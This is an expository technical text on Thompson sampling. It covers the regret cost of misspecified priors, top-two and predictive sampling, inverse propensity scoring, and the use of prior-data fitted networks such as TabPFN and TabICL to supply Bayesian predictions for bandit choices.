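An uneven split between equal options adds no regret, but it can matter for other reasons. A platform that allocates jobs to equally good workers may owe them similar amounts of work. A researcher who later wants to estimate the difference between two vaccines may have little data on one of them, and the usual confidence intervals may be wrong because they assume that early results did not influence the sample sizes. Han shows that the usual normal approximation remains valid for worse options and for a single best one, but not for options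 that tie for best. The correct distribution for tied options depends only on how many options tie, and an analyst can simulate it to build valid intervals.

### What a wrong prior costs

The posterior needs no correction for the way the shop chose its layouts. Each choice depended only on earlier data, so its probability given those data is the same for every possible pair of success rates and cancels in Bayes' theorem. The prior matters more than in a fixed experiment, though, because it influences which data the shop collects. Data eventually outweigh a bad prior if results keep coming in for every option, but the loop doesn't try an option that the prior makes look hopeless, so that option's estimate stays where the prior put it.

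Skipping unpromising options is also one of the method's main strengths. As Cai and colleagues point out, an option whose prior probability of being best is below 1/T is used less than once on average in T rounds. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 readers, and the headlines leave about 20 articles with a prior probability above 1/10,000. The general bound on the regret per reader is 0.59, which is nearly useless. A bound that counts only the 20 plausible articles, plus a small term for the other 980, is 0.18. If the headlines are misleading, the method skips the best article too.

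#### Two candidate models

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, work out the cost in the simplest case, with two options and only two possible descriptions of them. Let p be the prior probability of the true description. In the worst case the regret grows like

$$\sqrt{T/p}\quad\text{when } p \text{ is small,}\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\quad\text{when } p \text{ is close to 1.}$$

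In the examples behind these rates, a familiar option succeeds half the time under both descriptions. A new option's success rate is higher than that by Δ under one description and lower by Δ under the other. The chooser learns nothing about which description is correct by using the familiar option, because both predict the same results for it.

Suppose the new option is really better, but the prior gives this a probability p of only 1 percent. Thompson sampling starts by trying the new option 1 percent of the time, which would be about 100 tries in T = 10,000 rounds. That is too few to detect a gap smaller than about 1/√(pT), so Liu and Li set the gap Δ below that, at 1/√(8pT), or 3.5 percentage points. A chooser who never learns that the new option is better loses ΔT, or about 350 successes. If the new option is really worse, and the prior gives this a probability of 99 percent, Thompson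 sampling wastes about 100 tries and loses an average of 0.035 successes on each, or about 3.5 in total. The loss is therefore about a hundred times as large when the prior's confidence is misplaced.

These figures are rough. The constants Liu and Li prove are much smaller, and their upper bounds assume that no outcome is vastly more probable under one description than under the other.

Their proof rests on a neat fact about Bayesian updating. Let p_t be the probability of the true description after some rounds, ℓ* the likelihood of the next outcome under it, and ℓ_η the likelihood under description η. Averaging over outcomes x that really come from ℓ* gives

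$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{p_{t+1}}\right] = \sum_x \ell^*(x)\,\frac{\sum_\eta p_t(\eta)\,\ell_\eta(x)}{p_t\,\ell^*(x)} = \frac{1}{p_t}\sum_\eta p_t(\eta)\sum_x \ell_\eta(x) = \frac{1}{p_t}.$$

So 1/p_t is a martingale, whichever option the chooser uses, and the probability assigned to the truth has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. Data therefore rarely mislead the chooser badly, and the harm in the example comes from data the chooser never collects.

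#### Slightly wrong priors

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any number of options and any pair of priors. They compare Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Let ε be the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and let B be the largest possible gap between the best and worst options' averages. Over T rounds, the wrong prior changes the total expected reward by at most

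$$2\,T^2\,\varepsilon\,B.$$

The factor T² comes from multiplying two quantities that each grow with T. In any one round, the two posteriors lead to different choices with probability at most 2ε on average, so the chance that the two versions make different choices at some point in T rounds is at most 2Tε. Once they do, the loss can be up to B in each of T rounds. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10 after ten rounds, and from 50 rounds on it is no smaller than the largest possible loss. For some priors, with many more options than rounds, the loss does grow like T²ε, so a better proof couldn't remove the square.

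The distance between the earlier priors, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 8), is 0.54 for a single option, and the bound is useless even for one round. The bound is better suited to cases where the prior is nearly correct and there are few rounds, as on a news site that can show a new reader only a few articles before the reader leaves. The site can estimate the prior from previous readers. In a simulation with six options and ten rounds per reader, Simchowitz and colleagues found that learning the average of each option clearly improved on a generic prior. Also learning which options tend to be good together brought the results close to those of the correct prior, but this took thousands of readers.

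The bound also applies to rules that use several draws, but it grows in proportion to the number of draws, so it is 1,000 times as large for a rule that averages 1,000 draws. Using one draw gives a worse expected result in a single decision, but it makes the choice less sensitive to small errors in the prior.

#### A penalty that doesn't shrink

Cai and colleagues measure the error in the prior by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Let KL be the divergence of the assumed prior for one option from the true one, with the same prior for every option. The regret per round, compared with always using the best option, is then at most

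$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K\cdot \text{KL}}{2}}.$$

The first term is the bound for a correct prior, and it shrinks as T grows. The second term doesn't depend on T at all. To see why, imagine a world in which the assumed prior is correct. Thompson sampling's regret there is at most the first term. The real world differs from it only in how the options' rates come about, which happens once, before the first round, so playing longer doesn't make the two worlds any more different. A standard inequality converts this difference into a limit on how much the average regret can change, and that limit is the second term. (The same argument covers predictions from a trained network, with the network's prediction loss in place of KL.)

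KL can be enormous even when ε is tiny, so a constant penalty per round is not always better than one that grows with T. If the assumed prior gives probability zero to something that happens 1 percent of the time, ε may be as small as 0.01 while KL is infinite. The bound can also be very pessimistic. If the true prior is Beta(2, 8) and the analyst uses the nearly identical Beta(2, 7), the penalty for two options is still 0.12 per round. The actual penalty must be far smaller in a long run, since both priors leave every rate possible. But Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the mismatch grows only like ln T and the regret per round never shrinks, so no proof could show that the penalty always fades.

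#### Why the guarantees don't conflict

Thompson sampling has a regret per round that goes to zero on any fixed problem, as long as the prior leaves the truth possible. That seems to contradict a penalty that never fades. Liu and Li's rate shows how both can be true. Dividing √(T/p) by T gives a regret per round of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{pT}}.$$

If p stays at one in a million, this falls to 0.1 after 100 million rounds and keeps falling. But over a horizon of only a million rounds, the average loss per round can still be large. The fixed-problem guarantee describes what happens to a single problem as T grows. In the worst-case analysis, T is fixed first and the hardest problem for that T is found afterward, so the prior probability of the truth may shrink as T increases. The worst-case analysis is more relevant to a shop with a known number of visitors, because a guarantee that takes effect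 only over a much longer horizon is of little use to it.

All of this assumes that the model can represent the process that generates the data. If success rates depend on the time of day and the model ignores this, more data may not fix the error. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling in such cases as poorly understood, and analyses it for two options.

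Approximating the posterior can do similar damage even when the prior and the model are right. An approximation with a small error that never goes away can make regret grow in proportion to T. If it always gives a worse option an extra 1 percent chance of winning the draw, and that option is 0.2 worse, the chooser loses 20 successes on average in every 10,000 rounds. If the approximation is too narrow, the better option may have practically no chance of winning a draw. Making a small share of choices at random can fix this second problem, because results then keep arriving for every option, but it can't fix the first, because more data would not reduce that error.

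### Flattening the probabilities and testing the top two

People running a trial may want a less lopsided allocation than Thompson sampling gives. One common adjustment raises each option's probability of being best to a power c and rescales the results to add up to one. With c = 1/2, A's share rises from 19.2 to 32.8 percent. With c = 0 every option gets the same share, and with c = 2 A's share drops to 5.3 percent. The chooser can use c = 2 without computing the probabilities, by taking two draws, replacing both if their winners differ, and choosing the common winner once they agree. For most other powers, the analyst has to compute the probabilities first. After the adjustment, the choices no longer match the probabilities of being best, so the bounds above don't apply.

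A larger change makes sense when the aim is to find the best option and stop. Once an option has a 95 percent chance of being best, Thompson sampling gives the others together only one round in twenty, so the evidence needed to reach 99 percent comes in slowly. Russo proposes top-two Thompson sampling, in which the chooser takes a draw as usual and uses the winner half the time. The other half, the chooser keeps drawing until a different option wins and uses that one. With only A and B, each gets half the rounds.

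Russo tested the top-two rule on five options with success rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60 percent more tries than the top-two rule to reach 95 percent confidence, and over 250 percent more to reach 99 percent. The top-two rule also needed less than half as many tries as an equal split. About half of its tries went to the best option and most of the rest to the option with a rate of 0.4, which is the hardest to rule out. In a clinical trial, this means about half of the people get something other than the apparent best treatment. That is reasonable if the result will guide treatment for years, but not if the trial includes most of the people who will ever need treatment.

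### Options that change over time

An option's success rate may change over time, as when a page layout loses its appeal or a route fills up with traffic. Thompson sampling can handle this badly even if it tracks the changes perfectly. Liu, Van Roy and Xu (2023), in *Nonstationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, describe an option that always has a success rate of 0.99 and another whose rate is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. In every round there is a 99 percent chance that the second option's rate is redrawn. Its chance of success is therefore never more than 50.5 percent, whatever happened before, so the first option is always the right choice. But Thompson sampling draws a rate of 1 for the second option at least 49.5 percent of the time, and then chooses it. On average, it loses more than a fifth of a success per round to learn a rate that will probably be replaced by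 the next round.

Many existing methods for options whose rates change over time give more weight to recent data, or discard old data, and then apply Thompson sampling. This improves their estimates of the current rates, but they still don't account for how long new information will stay useful.

Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which replaces the draw of a rate with a draw of future outcomes. In each round, the chooser

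1. simulates a sequence of future outcomes for every option, beginning with the round after next,
2. works out each option's expected next outcome as if that sequence were already known, and
3. chooses the option with the highest value.

In the example, the second option's outcomes from the round after next onward give almost no information about its next outcome. Its value in step 2 is therefore never above 0.51, and the chooser always takes the first option. If the options don't change, an endless sequence of outcomes would reveal each option's rate exactly, so step 2 would return that rate and the method would be the same as Thompson sampling. In that case it keeps Thompson sampling's guarantees, unlike choosing by a single simulated outcome.

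Liu and colleagues found that predictive sampling did better than Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. They also show that in some environments it succeeds nearly every time and Thompson sampling almost never does. When options keep changing, regret can still grow in proportion to T, because there is always something new to learn. Predictive sampling also needs a model of how the options change, and analysts will often know less about those changes than about the options themselves.

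### Recording the probability of each choice

After a few months the shop might want to know how a different rule would have done with the same visitors. It can answer from its records if they include the probability of each choice. Suppose the shop's rule chose option a_i for visitor i with probability π₀(a_i), the outcome was r_i, and the new rule would have chosen a_i with probability π_new(a_i). The estimated average outcome of the new rule over n visitors is

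$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_0(a_i)}.$$

This method, called inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to results that the old rule was unlikely to collect. In the table of four visitors, B was shown to visitors 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities 0.808, 0.670 and 0.814, and only the last two bought something. The estimate for a rule that always shows B is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0}{0.808}+\frac{1}{0.670}+\frac{1}{0.814}\right) = 0.68.$$

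An estimate from four visitors is very noisy, but its average over many repetitions of the experiment is B's true success rate, provided each result is divided by the probability B had of being chosen at that moment. Dividing instead by B's overall share of visitors, 0.75, gives B's plain average, 2 sales in 3. This average tends to be too low in a live run, because an option that starts with bad luck gets fewer chances to recover.

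A single draw picks an option but doesn't show how likely that choice was, so the shop has to compute the probability separately. Jeunen (2025), in *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling*, calls estimating it by simulation too computationally demanding for most applications and gives exact formulas for normal and beta posteriors with any number of options. The beta formula extends Miller's, and its number of terms multiplies with each rival option. With nine rivals that have each failed a hundred times, it would have about 10¹⁸ terms, so the single integral described earlier is the practical choice.

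The weights can also become very large. If the old rule chose an option with a probability of one in a thousand, a single success with it counts as a thousand successes. Giving every option a minimum probability, say 1 percent, keeps all the weights at or below 100. The shop loses some sales by showing layouts that are almost certainly worse, but a layout that the prior wrongly rated as poor will still be shown to at least about 100 of the next 10,000 visitors.

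## When a trained neural network supplies the predictions

When a news site publishes an article, it has no clicks to learn from, but it does have the headline. A neural network trained on the site's older articles can learn which kinds of headline people click on, whereas a beta prior can't take text as input. Given a headline and the clicks so far, the trained network outputs the probability that the next reader will click. It replaces both the prior and the likelihood, and the site has to work out from the network's predictions how likely each article is to be the best.

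### Networks trained to output the predictive distribution

A prior-data fitted network is a neural network that takes a whole data set as input and outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution for a new case. TabPFN and TabICL are well-known examples that work on tables of features and outcomes. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, describe the training as a loop.

1. Draw a rule for generating data from a large collection of such rules.
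2. Use the rule to generate a small table of cases and their outcomes.
3. Hide the outcomes of some cases and let the network predict them from the rest.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each hidden outcome.

The weights then stay fixed. A user supplies a real data set as part of the input, and the network makes its prediction.

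Training of this kind leads towards Bayesian prediction because of how the average loss splits up. Let q be the network's prediction for a case x given data D, and let p be the exact posterior predictive distribution when the collection of rules serves as the prior. Then

$$\text{average loss} = C + E_{D,x}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\Big].$$

The constant C is the loss of the exact Bayesian prediction. The second term can't be negative, and it is zero only if the network makes that same prediction. A real network can at best approximate that prediction, because its size and training are limited.

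The problems such a network was trained on therefore act as its prior. If the success rates of the training options come from the uniform distribution, simulated options with 2 successes in 3 tries succeed on the next try 60 percent of the time, so a well-trained network outputs 0.6 for option B. If the training rates come from Beta(2, 8) instead, it outputs 0.308 for B and 0.367 for A, so A has the higher mean. An analyst can write down Beta(2, 8) and argue about it, but it is much harder to say what thousands of synthetic tables imply about page layouts.

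### Recovering uncertainty about the average

The output for B, 0.6, is a forecast of one noisy outcome. An option with 299 successes in 498 tries would also get 0.6, although it has a more than 99 percent chance of having a better average than A, compared with 81 percent for B. The two forecasts differ only in how they respond to new data. One more failure would lower B's forecast to 0.5 but the other option's only to 0.599.

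In the one-at-a-time simulation described earlier, the network supplies the probability of each next outcome. After several hundred steps, the average of the simulated outcomes is approximately one draw of the option's long-run average, which can be used for Thompson sampling or for counting how often each option comes out best.

Cai and colleagues tested this against simpler uses of the same network. They trained it on 2,500 synthetic options, each with two features, and then ran 500 repetitions of a problem with 10 new options. The options fell into two groups, with success rates that averaged under 10 percent in one and over 90 percent in the other, and the features didn't show which group an option belonged to. Five rules chose options with the same trained network:

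- always take the option with the highest predicted success rate
- do that 90 percent of the time and choose at random otherwise
- simulate one outcome per option and take the best
- simulate 500 independent outcomes per option and take the best average
- simulate 500 outcomes one at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, and take the best average

Choosing by one simulated outcome per option never stopped exploring, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, if two options have known success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and ties are split at random, this rule picks the worse one 40 percent of the time. It therefore loses an average of 0.08 successes per round, however much data come in. Several earlier papers had proposed the rule, and Cai and colleagues point out that the outcomes in those papers' problems had almost no noise.

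Independent outcomes failed in the opposite way. Their average settles on the network's current forecast, so the rule amounts to always taking the option that looks best now, and it explores too little to find out when it is wrong. The fifth rule did best, with regret close to that of exact Thompson sampling using the true prior and likelihood. A version that could only learn a single beta prior for each option did less well, because one beta distribution describes two separate groups badly.

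#### News headlines

For the second test, Cai and colleagues used articles from a Microsoft data set of news clicks, training on 9,122 and holding out 2,280. DistilBERT, a small language model, turned each headline into numbers, which a second network combined with the article's record of clicks. The choosers again picked from 10 articles at a time, in 500 repetitions, with 500 simulated outcomes per article.

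The researchers tested the uncertainty estimates by drawing simulated averages for every held-out article before it had any clicks and using them to build intervals for its true click rate. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, without any later adjustment. Intervals from an ensemble of 50 networks, a standard way to measure a network's uncertainty, did very badly. The networks may agree that articles with similar headlines average a 50 percent click rate, while one such article's own rate could be 30 or 70 percent. Their disagreement measures uncertainty about the average, but choosing between articles requires the uncertainty about each article's own rate.

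The methods that used headline text also had the lowest regret, though it was only modestly lower than that of Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no text. The test is a limited guide to performance on a real site because the clicks were simulated from each article's recorded rate, and the researchers had shifted those rates to centre on 50 percent to speed up learning. Real click rates are usually a few percent, and learning them takes many more readers.

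Simulating only 500 outcomes gave about the same regret as filling in every missing one, while simulating fewer gave higher regret. One choice among 10 articles still takes 5,000 predictions in sequence. The average from a short simulation also varies by chance. If the program averages only the 500 simulated outcomes and the rates are near 50 percent, an article whose true rate is 5 points lower gets the higher average about 6 percent of the time, even when the network predicts both rates exactly.

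A network can also be trained to predict directly which option is best. It then outputs the probability that each option is best, so no simulation is needed. Cai and colleagues found that such a network did about as well as the network that predicts outcomes when trained on 2,500 options, but much worse when trained on only 25. They suspect this is because knowing which option was best gives less information than knowing the outcomes, which also show how much better it was.

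### What a low prediction loss guarantees

The penalty for a wrong prior in the previous section carries over, with the network's prediction loss in place of the error in the prior. Let ℓ be the total loss over one option's T outcomes, averaged over options, and let ℓ* be the lowest possible value. With K options, the regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}\,(\ell - \ell^*)}.$$

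ℓ is useful because the site can estimate it from old data before showing anyone an article. The estimate still applies when the network's own mistakes affect which data come in, provided the order of an option's outcomes carries no information. ℓ adds up the errors over the whole sequence of outcomes, and under that condition, choosing adaptively which ones to reveal can't produce a larger expected error than that total.

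The guarantee is far too weak to explain the experiments. If every prediction is off by one percentage point when the true probability is 50 percent, each adds about 0.0002 to the excess loss, or 0.1 over 500 outcomes. With ten options, the penalty is then 0.71 per round, where the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would require an excess loss of 0.002 over all 500 outcomes. The case for the method on a particular problem therefore rests mainly on tests like those above. Because ℓ* is also unknown, comparing two networks' losses shows which predicts better but not how far the better one is from the best possible.

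### Choices that depend on the person

A news site knows something about each reader, and the best article for one reader may not be the best for another. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extend the method to this case. They start from what the site would do with complete data, which is to fit a rule that maps a reader's features to an article. For each new reader, the program

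1. simulates the features of future readers,
2. fills in every missing outcome, including how past readers would have reacted to articles they didn't see,
3. fits the rule to the completed table, and
4. shows the reader the article that the rule picks.

The designer chooses how to fit the rule and can add fairness or resource limits without changing the rest of the method. The tests used 10 options, 500 rounds and five features per person. Averaged over 500 tasks, the method had clearly lower regret than three simpler rules based on the same network. It also did better than two standard methods that assume outcomes depend linearly on the features.

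Their bound replaces ln K with an entropy H, which measures how uncertain the fitted rule's choices for the T people are before any outcomes come in:

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\,H}{2T}} + \sqrt{2\,(\ell - \ell^*)}.$$

Here ℓ is summed over the options. If the same article is best for everybody, H is at most ln K and the first term is the same as before. If each reader's best article were uncertain and independent of the others', H would grow in proportion to T and the bound would be useless. Simple rules fall between these cases. For example, for a linear rule that chooses between two options, H grows at most in proportion to the number of features times ln T.

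Regret here means how far a method falls short of the best rule of the chosen type, so a method can have low regret and still choose badly if no rule of that type suits the readers. The theory also assumes that the site knows the distribution of readers' features, which it can usually estimate from past visitors.

### Estimating the spread from growing portions of the data

*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long simulations and uses TabICL as is, without training it on the chooser's own past problems. It estimates how uncertain the current forecast is from how much the network's forecast changed as the data grew. If the forecast changed a lot when the data doubled from 500 to 1,000 cases, it will probably change again.

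Suppose single outcomes have variance σ², and let m_t be the forecast from the first t outcomes. If m_t is close to the average of those outcomes, the change from m_s to m_t has variance σ²(1/s − 1/t). Multiplying the squared change by st/(t − s) therefore gives σ² on average. The method takes forecasts after 2, 4, 8, 16 outcomes and so on, up to the last power of two that fits in the data, and averages these products:

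$$\hat V = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{t_j\,t_{j-1}}{t_j - t_{j-1}}\,\big(m_{t_j} - m_{t_{j-1}}\big)^2.$$

It then draws the option's average from a normal distribution whose mean is the value of m at the last of these points, t_J, and whose variance is V̂/t_J. With 10,000 outcomes this takes 13 forecasts. An earlier version of the estimate would need about 10,000 forecasts, and the one-at-a-time simulation needs hundreds for every draw.

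The saving makes the variance estimate rough. If the changes are roughly normal, averaging the squares of J changes gives a relative error of about √(2/J), or about 40 percent when J is 12. Option A has 50 tries, but the method uses only the first 32 until the 64th comes in. Even if a network predicted perfectly for options with uniformly distributed success rates, the variance estimated at 32 tries would be on average 36 percent too small, because the prior damps the early changes. By 63 tries, that same estimate would be 23 percent too large, because the exact posterior has narrowed. Option B, with three tries, has no estimate. Tan and colleagues start each run with five tries of every option, which gives a variance based on a single change.

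They compared the method with six others on 16 problems, repeating each five times and running most for 10,000 rounds. Eight of the problems were synthetic, and eight were classification tasks in which choosing the right category counts as a success. The method had the best average rank on both sets. The table shows the total regret on some of the problems.

| Problem | PFN-TS | Best other method |
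|---|---|---|
| Friedman (synthetic, curved effects) | 233 | 680 (Bayesian trees) |
| Linear (synthetic) | 261 | 67 (linear Thompson sampling) |
| Eye state from brain recordings | 626 | 2,113 (boosted trees) |
| Gas sensors | 351 | 489 (linear Thompson sampling) |
| Forest cover | 3,441 | 3,458 (linear Thompson sampling) |
| Space shuttle | 681 | 108 (Bayesian trees) |

The method did best where the effects were curved or uneven, and did worse than a linear model where they were linear. The forest cover result is practically a tie because the average varied by several hundred between repetitions. In the shuttle task, most of the seven options produce no successes for many rounds, so the forecasts hardly change and give little information about the uncertainty.

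Tan and colleagues also replayed data from a trial that randomly assigned 349 people at risk of harmful drinking to no phone notification, a standard one or a tailored one each day for 30 days. The method had the highest estimated rate of people opening the app by the end, but Bayesian trees did better over shorter periods. In another comparison, drawing the next noisy outcome instead of the average raised regret substantially, as Cai and colleagues had also found. Always choosing the option with the highest forecast was sometimes competitive when the best option was easy to identify.

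#### Limits of the cheaper method

Tan and colleagues run TabICL both on separate data for each option and on all the data together, with the option's name as an extra feature, and keep whichever version predicts better. In the shared version, the errors for different options are related, but the method still draws each option's average independently. It therefore miscalculates the probability that each option is best, even when the distribution for each option is correct. Tan and colleagues call the shared version a heuristic, and their regret bound covers only the separate one.

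The bound adds a penalty for the gap between the method's choice probabilities and those of exact Thompson sampling. As with the wrong priors in the previous section, this penalty can grow with the square of the number of rounds. If the gap is 1 percent in every round, the penalty after 100 rounds could be half the largest possible loss.

Tan and colleagues stress slow speed more than any other limitation. A run of 10,000 rounds takes a few hours on a fast graphics processor, or about a second per choice. That is acceptable for a daily phone notification but slow for a busy website.

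### When the predictions contradict each other

True Bayesian predictions satisfy the martingale condition described earlier, so a simulated outcome leaves the forecast unchanged on average. A network's design doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a network predicts a success probability of 0.6 for B, 0.5 after a failure, and 0.70 after a success, where the exact value is 0.667. The average forecast after one simulated try is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, so simulation has raised B's forecast by 2 percentage points on average without any real data. The order of outcomes also affects their probability. A success followed by a failure has probability 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18, but a failure followed by a success has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

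Anyone can run this check on a network by making three predictions per option. A drift in one step does little harm, but simulation repeats the step hundreds of times, so the drifts may add up. Tan and colleagues say that neither TabPFN nor TabICL satisfies the condition exactly. Their proof requires the drift at the i-th outcome to shrink faster than about 1/i^1.5, which they assume rather than show.

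In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) examined how much the violations matter in practice. They used TabPFN for one-at-a-time simulation and measured the uncertainty about the coefficients of a regression fitted to the completed data. Earlier researchers had found that TabPFN breaks the martingale condition, so one team had stopped using its predictions after the first simulated step. Ng and colleagues found that it also breaks a looser version of the condition, but they kept simulating with it and tested the results directly.

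The test covered 30 situations, 11 synthetic and 19 based on real data, with 100 data sets drawn in each. A 95 percent region should contain the true coefficients in about 95 of the 100. TabPFN's regions contained them at least that often in 22 of the 30 situations, and often in all 100 data sets, so the regions were often wider than necessary. Coverage was below 90 percent in four situations, with a low of 78 percent. All four had yes-or-no outcomes, the most common kind in choices between web pages or treatments. The simulations stabilized after 500 steps in most cases and after 1,000 in the slower ones.

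Coverage that low would distort the estimated chance that an option is best. If intervals for a single average contained the truth 78 percent of the time instead of 95, and the errors were normal and centred on zero, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 times too small. A reported 95 percent chance that one option beats another should then be about 85 percent. Regions that are too wide pull the reported chances towards 50 percent. The tests measured coverage for regression coefficients, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen with the averages of competing options.

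Ng and colleagues conclude that the usual conditions are stricter than they need to be, and recommend checking in each application that the simulated quantity levels off. This check is sensible, but a simulation can level off at the wrong value. The bound from Cai and colleagues gives another reason some inconsistency may be harmless. It holds even for networks whose predictions contradict each other, because exact predictions are always consistent and a network that predicts nearly as well as possible must therefore be nearly consistent. But the bound helps only if the excess loss is small on the chooser's own kind of problem, and nobody has measured that loss for a general-purpose network on a new shop's page layouts.

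General language models are probably a worse source of these simulations. Ng and colleagues note that these models' forecasts, unlike TabPFN's, depend on the order of the examples in the input, and that the models are trained to predict text rather than to make Bayesian predictions.

### Bias from small data sets

The forecasts can have the right spread but the wrong centre. Shi and colleagues fed TabPFN 20 random samples of 100 protein mutations each, and each time asked for the average effect of one particular mutation on stability. Six answers were positive and 14 negative, and a model fitted to all 8,754 mutations gave a small negative value. Part of this disagreement is ordinary sampling variation. But in their experiments, even the average over many small samples often missed the truth, a gap they call limited-context bias.

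Bayesian methods normally have some bias of this kind. The uniform prior moves B's estimate from 0.667 to 0.6, and the problems a network was trained on move its estimates in the same way, most strongly for the options with the least data. If the prior is right, this improves the estimates on average, but it can still make the intervals unreliable for any particular true value. The bias is least likely to cancel when a well-tested option is compared with a new one.

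Shi and colleagues add random noise to the observed outcomes many times and run the network on each altered data set. They use the standard deviation of the new estimates to measure sampling variation. To guard against bias, they also widen the interval on each side by the largest distance between any new estimate and the original one. On seven real tasks with small samples, intervals without this widening contained a reference value, taken from a model fitted to much more data, between 61 and 84 percent of the time on average. With it, they contained the value between 97 and 100 percent of the time, and were about twice as wide as those of a benchmark that knew the true bias and variance.

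These are confidence intervals for one average at a time, so an analyst can't use them to count how often each option wins. They can still show when an estimate depends heavily on the sample. Using data from a job-training programme, Shi and colleagues had TabPFN estimate the effect of the training on people's earnings before it began, an effect that must be zero. For the same kind of person, the estimates ranged from a loss of about 676 dollars to a gain of about 952, depending on which participants were in the sample.
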